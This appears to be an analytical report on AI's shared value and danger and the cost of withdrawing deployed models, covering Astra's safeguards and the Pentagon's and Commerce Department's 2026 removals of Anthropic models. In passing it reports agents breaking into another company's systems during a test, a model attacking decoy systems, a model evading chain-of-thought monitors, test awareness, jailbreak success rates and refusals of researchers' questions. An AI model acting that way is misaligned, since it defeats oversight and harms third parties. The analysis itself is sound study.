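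The way developers train models is better evidence of a common cause than the table is. They improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and works best when a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with much of the progress in coding and mathematics. The method also suits hacking, because a computer can check whether an exploit has taken over a machine. OpenAI tested Astra in August and found large advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity, as one would expect if they had a common cause.

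AI has improved more slowly at tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Hacking ability may therefore become dangerous while AI is still a poor substitute for many of the people who use it. In that case, at least one kind of warning would come before dependence is complete.

### Ways to separate them

Value and danger are easiest to separate in narrow tools. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is valuable to a drug company but cannot plan a crime. However, a business that replaced one general model with twenty narrow tools would need people to pass work between them, and it bought the general model largely to avoid that work.

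The physicist Anthony Aguirre offers a broader version in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes limits on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing tools that lack at least one of the three. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that safeguards inside a model can't replace these limits. Teaching a model to refuse bomb-making requests would not prevent mass unemployment or keep a few companies from gaining enormous power, because those would come from customers using the model as its seller intended.

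The combination of properties Aguirre wants to limit may be where the danger lies, but it is also what customers increasingly pay for. OpenAI's coding agents already have a fair amount of all three properties, and its researchers say they would give up a third of their computing power to keep the agents. His limits would cause the least disruption if governments imposed them before such systems went on sale, because people would lose a product they hoped for rather than one they relied on. Applying the limits to models already in use would amount to withdrawing those models, with much of the disruption that causes.

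Another method is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. This keeps a model from reproducing a dangerous laboratory protocol from memory, and ordinary customers will hardly notice if the missing texts are few and specialised. But a user can paste the protocol in, an agent with internet access can look it up, and a sufficiently capable model may work it out from general biology. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because much of what a model needs to fix a bug is an understanding of how to exploit it.

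Developers can instead leave the ability in place and control who uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, to the public without its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got those functions first, and other defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, which screen conversations for signs of misuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests on OpenAI's test set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

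That is a big improvement, though about one attempt in twelve still got through. It also protects only against misuse by users. Astra still has the hacking ability, which is available to anyone who steals the model and to the model itself if it misbehaves. OpenAI recognises this and treats a model's unauthorised actions as a separate route to harm, both during development and after release. In July, agents in one of its own cyber tests had broken into another company's systems.

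### What safety costs in usefulness

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. *Path to Astra* does not say how often that happens, so a customer could not use it to calculate the loss. Monitoring the model's actions also has a "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which gives no amount.

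OpenAI's reported results suggest that safety training doesn't have to make a model less useful, and may even make it more so. The company says Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. After the July break-in, it gave both models very hard hacking tasks with decoy systems nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the assigned work. Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

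These are the developer's own results for a product it was about to sell. Astra is also a more capable model than Sol, so its improvement over Sol does not show how useful it would have been without the safety training. Measuring that would require training two versions of the same model, with and without the safety training, and comparing them on customers' work. Astra may also have recognised the decoys; Mowshowitz describes it as highly aware of when it is being tested.

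Thorstad argues that some technical proposals for making agents accept shutdown impose a heavy "safety tax", meaning a large loss of performance. These proposals would change how an agent forms its preferences, which goes much further than training a model to refuse certain requests. His claim is therefore consistent with refusal training causing little loss of performance.

The commercial counterclaim, that better-aligned models sell better, has some merit. No business wants an agent that deletes its data or makes unapproved payments, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to do either. Fixing such faults improves the product, so a developer would have reason to do it even if it cared nothing about catastrophe.

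Customers can reward only the good behaviour they can see. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble, and can sometimes evade them when testers tell it to. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests, although it scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. A customer whose code works has no way to notice this and little reason to pay for a fix. Investors may not want to pay for one either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company would have little reason to do this if safety reliably paid for itself.

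### Which dangers can be removed cheaply

Developers can probably remove specialised hazards with little loss of value to customers, as long as few customers need the knowledge and those few can apply for access. Detailed help with biological weapons is the clearest case. Reducing everyday carelessness by agents also sacrifices little, since customers want it gone. Restricting advanced hacking sacrifices more, because some of the people who lose access are defenders who need to fix security flaws, but most of Astra's customers can do without it.

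The premise that AI's value and danger come from the same capabilities is much stronger for dangers that arise from general competence. An agent that can pursue a goal for days could also pursue the wrong goal for days, and no filter removes only the second ability. Likewise, the faster AI research that some people hope for is the same capability that others fear. The social harms on Aguirre's list are no easier to remove, because they come from permitted use. For these dangers, a developer can add monitoring and hope that alignment training holds, or sell a less autonomous product.

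The exit cost therefore depends on what the warning is about. If criminals are using a model to break into hospitals, its developer can quickly switch off the advanced cyber functions, and most customers will be able to keep working. If the model has begun to act against instructions during long tasks, the developer has to stop offering long tasks, and customers may already have organized their work around them.

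## What it costs to take deployed AI away

Wide use of AI makes it harder to take away only if people rely on it. An estate agent who asks a chatbot to tidy up a listing and a bank that screens every loan application with a model both count as AI users, but only the bank would have much trouble stopping. Most surveys measure how many people or firms use AI at all, but the entrenchment argument depends on how much worse off those users would be without it.

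### Working out an exit cost

For a single firm, the exit cost over a given period is

exit cost = (V − S) × m + K

where V is the value per month the firm gets from its AI, S is the value per month it would get from a substitute, m is the number of months, and K is the one-off cost of changing over.

A hypothetical firm gets $1.0 million a month from an AI model. It would get $0.9 million from a rival model, or $0.3 million from staff working without AI.

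| Over six months | Monthly loss | One-off cost | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the rival model | $0.1m | $0.5m | $1.1m |
| Do without AI | $0.7m | $2.0m | $6.2m |

Doing without AI costs more than five times as much as switching, and the difference grows with time. Over two years, switching would cost $2.9 million and doing without $18.8 million. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 was a switch. The formula gives a pause zero cost for this firm, because the model it uses keeps running. It counts only users' costs, so it leaves out what investors in data centres would lose.

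Deeper reliance on AI raises the exit cost. Staff who stop doing a job get worse at it, which lowers S, and a firm that has let those staff go must hire and train new ones, which raises K. If the hypothetical firm's staff could produce only $0.1 million a month without AI, a six-month pause would cost $7.4 million even if the changeover cost stayed the same.

### How many people use AI

According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8 percent of US businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so a business that drafted one newsletter with a chatbot counts. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. TechInformed reports a slightly higher figure from a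 US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026. That was close to what businesses had predicted six months earlier.

Other US surveys give much larger numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them for the Federal Reserve.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
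| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it daily in the previous week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workforce employed at firms that use large language models | November 2025 | 54% |
| Workforce employed at firms that use any AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Much of the spread between the estimates comes from how they count firms and workers. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9 percent of the total, but they employ 56 percent of the workforce and are the most likely to use AI. The 78 percent figure comes from executives and includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, even those who don't use it themselves. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel some pressure to report AI use.

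The table's closest measure of depth of use is the 12 percent who use generative AI daily. Executives' answers about hours of use also suggest light use, with 35 percent saying up to an hour a week and 29 percent saying between one and five hours.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examines how firms use AI, based on answers that about 117,000 businesses gave to the Census Bureau between November 2025 and early 2026. Only about one in ten of the businesses surveyed responded. Of the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help staff with tasks the staff still do. Of the firms that have handed tasks over to AI, 71 percent have handed over only a small number.

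These firms could mostly go back to working without AI, because the people who know the work are still there. Only 2 percent of firms reported AI-related job losses. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report a fall in employment. This is a correlation in a small group, but it fits the premise that deep use makes AI harder to give up, since those firms are losing the people who could take over from it.

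A yes-or-no survey question also misses increased use by respondents who had already said yes. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the share of firms reporting AI use to the Census Bureau rose by only a few percentage points. Anthropic also sells abroad and may have taken customers from rivals, which could explain part of the gap, but growth that fast suggests existing users were buying a lot more AI.

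### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Economists have studied one sudden withdrawal in detail. On 1 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns, then lifted the block late that month. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in those countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally.

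Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two business days, but this figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can install) by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4 percent of these programmers published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and the drop in releases was gone by the third business day. Meanwhile, Italians got round the block by using tools that disguise a user's location.

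The economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to record any output in the first two business days, but the effect then shrank. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine tasks such as debugging. The novices may have improved because they had been spending a long time on ChatGPT's mistakes. In a test the paper cites, 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong.

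*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer comparison, tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the four weeks of the ban. It found that losing ChatGPT cut programmers' code output by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. ChatGPT had increased novices' output the most, which contradicts the finding that novices did better without it.

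Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effect, because programmers design, write and test software in longer cycles. This is a reasonable objection, and the days just before Easter were also a poor time to measure. But a four-month window gives Italy and its neighbours more time to diverge for unrelated reasons. Even if the larger estimate is right, the loss was modest. For a programmer whose work is worth €5,000 a month, 6.4 percent is €320.

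The ban also removed only one product. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, and so did Claude and Google's Bard. In the formula, S was close to V for anyone willing to switch. ChatGPT had also had little time to become part of anyone's job. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that OpenAI counted roughly 100 million weekly users by November 2023. However, a person could become a weekly user by asking a single question. The Italian results show that a young product can disappear with little loss, but they are poor evidence about AI agents in 2026.

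### Programmers who would rather not go back

Software developers have since come to rely much more on AI. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and found them in 22 to 29 percent of projects by 21 February 2026. Most of these projects adopted agents between March and October 2025. In a sizeable share of projects, agents made at least 5 percent of the commits (saved changes to the code), and in some, more than 20 percent.

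The share is also rising quickly. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) tracked, commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6 percent of human and agent activity in December 2025 to 6.7 percent by March 2026. Half of the AI-attributed commits came from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. These counts miss AI-written code that a programmer pastes in without a label. They cover only public projects, and companies may use agents more or less than volunteers do.

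An experiment by METR comes closer than a count of commits to showing what would happen without the agents. In early 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, so taking it away would have saved them time. That August, METR began a larger study with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

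This time METR's experiment ran into trouble because people did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI.

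Among programmers from the earlier study, tasks now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. If the 18 percent figure is right, losing AI would make an average task take about 22 percent longer (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because the programmers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most, but it considers the data only weak evidence of how much larger.

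The refusals are good evidence that programmers now value AI, but they do not measure how much would be lost if it were taken away. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. People may also dislike working without AI even when the job takes no longer. And someone who turns down a task in an experiment might do the same work without AI if an employer withdrew the tool. OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would trade for their coding agents is a more direct guide to how much people value AI.

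Service outages are another source of evidence, but they usually last hours. Someone who loses AI for an afternoon can postpone the work and catch up the next day, whereas someone who loses it for six months has to find another way to do the job. But an outage comes without notice, so an hour of it may do more damage than an hour of a planned withdrawal. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable! (2026)* is a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models. Diaries can show how people cope, but not how much an employer loses.

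### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence on whether people can still work unaided after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had adopted such a system. They looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

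*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study had no control group, and the review notes that the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain it.

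A Norwegian trial did not find that doctors lost significant skill after working with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided skill in either group.

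The Norwegian study is closer to a withdrawal because the doctors actually lost the AI, but it is small. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval barely excludes a drop in the odds of detection as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The comparison is approximate because the trials counted slightly different growths. The AI had not measurably helped the experienced doctors, so their hospitals lost little by removing it.

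In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. AI helped people while they had it, but afterwards they did significantly worse on their own and gave up more often. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that participants who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, although weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask.

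By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that, among 211 undergraduates, those who could use AI while studying learned more than those who could not, and part of the gain remained after they lost access. This may be because they most often asked AI to explain concepts, which still requires thinking that students can skip when they ask for the answer.

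All of these experiments are short, and they mostly measure a failure to practise or learn. They provide little evidence about a profession in which nobody has worked unaided for ten years. Loss of skill could therefore plausibly raise the exit cost, but the evidence that it has already done so by much is mixed.

### The case that AI is spreading slowly

Some economists and computer scientists think deep dependence is still a long way off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow", taking decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the spread of those products through society, called diffusion. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of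 a new method and the AI code editor as an example of a product. People then have to start using the product and later adapt their habits to it. Each stage takes time, and he sees a big gap between a capable model and a useful product.

Safety is one reason for the delay. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but these tools often fail in real use, according to Prospect's account of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Another reason is the number of rare situations AI has to handle. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many rare situations come up on the road.

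The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the economy in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025). He argues that less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of spending. Much of the economy already consists of slow-moving sectors that governments run or subsidise, and he expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. Speeding up one stage of work also creates bottlenecks at other stages. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve each drug. Where people and AI work together, the weakest member of the team, increasingly the human, may limit how fast the team can work.

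Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, but more slowly than AI's builders think. He guesses that it will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. If so, output after five years would be about 2.5 percent higher than without AI. An economy that abandoned AI then would lose roughly that much output each year, not counting the cost of changing over.

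If these writers are right, the exit cost is still low in most of the economy and will stay low for years. A pause would also cost little, because few businesses would have plans that depended on the next model. The Census figures support this view. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, most American firms told the Bureau that they had not used AI in the past two weeks, and most of those that had were using it to help staff who could manage without it.

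Software is the main exception to slow diffusion, partly because a programmer can install an agent without waiting for a regulator and can often test its work within minutes. Coding agents went from rare to common in about eight months of 2025. Economy-wide averages obscure this change, much as the average speed-up in METR's experiment obscures the tasks that go from two hours to 20 hours without AI.

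The obstacles that slow adoption can also make AI harder to remove later. A hospital that needs years to approve an AI system and retrain its staff may need a long time to undo those changes, so AI could be hard to remove from the sectors that adopt it last.

AI developers are among the most dependent users, and their managers would have to order a voluntary pause. Withdrawing their own coding agents would slow almost everything they do, but they could keep those agents during a pause.

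## Two government orders to remove deployed models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice ordered the removal of Anthropic models that people were already using. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, which it had used since 2024. Anthropic switched off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the evening it received the order, three days after releasing them. Removal took longer where the models had been in use longer, as the entrenchment argument predicts, but the two cases also differed in other ways.

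### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks in late 2024. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. It ran on top of existing software and summarised information, working more like a chatbot than an agent, and was not connected to weapons.

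Much of this work went through Maven Smart System, a platform that the defence technology company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. MyJoyOnline's reprint of a BBC report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes analysts using Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other models then helped them identify possible targets. Some of Maven's prompts and automated workflows were also built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Replacing Claude therefore meant rebuilding parts of the platform, a source told Air Force Times.

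The Pentagon's leaders seem not to have noticed how much they relied on Claude until January 2026, after the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a possible threat to the military's access to Claude. In Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026), Michael recalls warning Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department depended on one software provider and had no alternative.

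According to the entrenchment argument, dependence should make people put up with a product they have doubts about. Here it was a reason to look for alternatives. Michael wanted several companies' models on the same terms, saying "I need redundancy", but he did not want the military to use less AI.

### The order and the resistance to it

The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed it to use AI for all lawful purposes, arguing that a supplier's restrictions could hinder military operations. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

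Talks failed in late February. On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to move to another provider. "This decision is final," Hegseth wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military kept using Claude in the war.

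Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered removal within 180 days, which works out at 2 September.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. The surrounding work is slower because engineers have to disconnect each integration separately, and the new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated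 that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

Users also had to learn the new model's faults, and Kahn worried that they would trust it too readily in the early stages.

Many people affected by the order did not want to stop using Claude. One contractor told Air Force Times that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff delayed because they were still creating workflows with Claude. An official said that people were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. That was reasonable for an individual office, since a settlement would have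 made an early changeover a waste of money.

Most of these accounts are anonymous, and many come from people who liked Claude. They are good evidence that users were annoyed, but they do not measure how much work the Pentagon lost. By contrast, Michael said in September that soldiers who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven liked them much better than Claude. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an obvious interest in calling the change a success.

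### Whether the Pentagon stopped

The department missed its deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, including all the Maven work "months ago", and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth announced the phase-out, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

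The BBC's sources said that Claude was still widely used as late as the week before the Pentagon's statement, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves open some use elsewhere in the department.

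Even with the delay, the Pentagon moved faster than Saunders's estimate suggested it could. Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked, so the department may have shortened its usual reviews. If so, part of the difficulty of leaving Claude came from the Pentagon's own procedures, which its leaders could choose to speed up.

The administration had acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged it in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government-wide ban, so Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reports that the company was still offering civilian agencies Claude for $1 per user in the autumn.

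In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found the designation before her to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

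The civilian agencies were able to keep Claude because a judge found legal faults in the ban, whether or not they could have managed without the model. Their continued use of it is therefore not evidence of entrenchment.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with safeguards against misuse, and offered Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a limited group. On 12 June, the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

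The government was worried about a jailbreak that could give users access to Mythos's hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this directive did not follow a fair or transparent process.

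Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable had just come out, so his reasons can hardly have included customers' long reliance on it. Developers can therefore be reluctant to withdraw a product even before anyone depends on it.

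Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable had been out for only three days, so that must mostly describe how many people had access, not how many had arranged their work around it. Companies that adopted it had worked without it until its release that Tuesday. The most exposed customers were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to find every internal tool that called either model, then disable it or send its requests elsewhere.

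Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, or to another developer's model. Greenberg Traurig warned that some would first need to check their contracts, testing procedures and industry rules. Its guide lists what companies might have to do but gives no figures for how many had trouble.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began. MeriTalk reports that by then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Bove adds that the company promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

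Customers got back a slightly different product. Fable now routed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm. Tighter limits on hacking could easily affect ordinary programming too, because the two overlap so much.

### How far entrenchment explains the difference

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
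| Time in use before the order | Over a year on classified networks | Three days |
| Notice | Six months | None |
| Time taken to stop | 220 days, by the Pentagon's account | Hours |
| Substitutes | Rival models, after security approval | Opus 4.8 and rival models, at once |
| Who bore the cost | Military users, Palantir, other contractors and Anthropic | Customers and Anthropic |
| Whether the order held | At the Pentagon, but late; courts blocked the wider ban | Yes, until the government lifted it |

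Entrenchment clearly explains some of the difference. Pentagon staff had spent months building agents and workflows around Claude and learning which of its answers to distrust, while Fable's customers had had three days. The one-off cost of changing over in the exit-cost formula was therefore much larger for the Pentagon.

But who could turn the model off also mattered. Anthropic could stop serving Fable to everyone at once. At the Pentagon, Claude ran inside the government's own systems, and the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model there after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Many separate offices and contractors had to remove it, and some hoped for a reprieve. A three-day-old model installed the same way might also have taken weeks to remove.

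The Pentagon also had six months to comply, whereas Anthropic had no notice, so part of the difference follows from the orders themselves. The long notice period may also reflect dependence. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the delay came from length of use. Comparing Pentagon offices that adopted Claude early with offices that adopted it late would be more informative.

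The Pentagon's decision also counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument, since dependence slowed the department's exit but did not prevent it. In wartime, its leaders gave up a product that many of their staff considered the best available. They went ahead even though one official predicted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". It probably helped that the burden fell mainly on the supplier and on subordinates who had to go back to Excel, rather than on the people giving the order. Anthropic's direct loss was a contract worth up to $200 million, small compared with its annual revenue of $14 billion at the time, although the company told the court that related cancellations could reach billions.

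### Other models were available both times

Neither order left anyone without AI. The Pentagon moved to OpenAI's and xAI's models, and Fable's customers still had Opus 4.8. The two cases therefore show the cost of changing models, but they are weak evidence about the cost of giving up AI altogether.

Giving up AI altogether could be quicker in the short run than switching models, so the Pentagon's seven months is not necessarily a minimum. An office that stops using AI has no new model to certify and no prompts to rewrite. Its losses come later, in every month that people do the work by hand. The return to Excel is a small example of those losses, but nobody has measured them.

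The Pentagon's switch may also have made a later withdrawal of all AI harder. The department is now less dependent on Claude and has several suppliers, which protects it if one of them fails or refuses its terms. But it has continued to spread AI through its work, and may well end up more dependent on AI overall. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a document to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

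### Neither order was about a model out of control

The entrenchment argument is ultimately about a warning that a widely used system may act against the people operating it. Both orders responded to other fears. The Commerce Department feared that users would get round Fable's safeguards, and the Pentagon feared that Claude, or Anthropic, would refuse to help at a critical moment.

The appeals court did consider the model's behaviour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government presented evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The court accepted the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. A model that declines a request is unreliable to its operator, but this is very different from secretly working against the operator. According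 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic resolved the refusals the court cited.

The June jailbreak counts as a warning sign, though a disputed one. The government acted on it quickly, when the exit cost was very low. That fits the rule that weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping when the exit cost is low. This case does not show what the same government would do after two years of heavy use.

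Evidence that a model had acted against its operators might make people either quicker or slower to give it up. Pentagon staff resisted the order partly because they thought it was stupid, and many would presumably have abandoned Claude sooner if they had caught it sabotaging their work. But such a discovery could also make customers doubt the model they would switch to. Anthropic trained both Fable and Opus 4.8, so a fault in its training methods might affect both, and rival developers use similar methods. Customers would then have no obvious replacement, and both withdrawals were manageable only because they had one.

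## Pausing new models while existing ones keep running

Both government orders of 2026 took away something people were using. A pause on new models would leave existing ones running, so a hospital or bank that depends heavily on them has no obvious reason to oppose it. This is a serious objection to the idea that wide use of AI is an obstacle to pausing.

A recent delay at Anthropic fits this objection well. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Anthropic's current models stayed available, so no customer lost a service.

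Heavy use of current models could even make a pause easier. Developers can keep selling access to those models while training is stopped, and they can use some of the chips set aside for the next model to serve existing customers.

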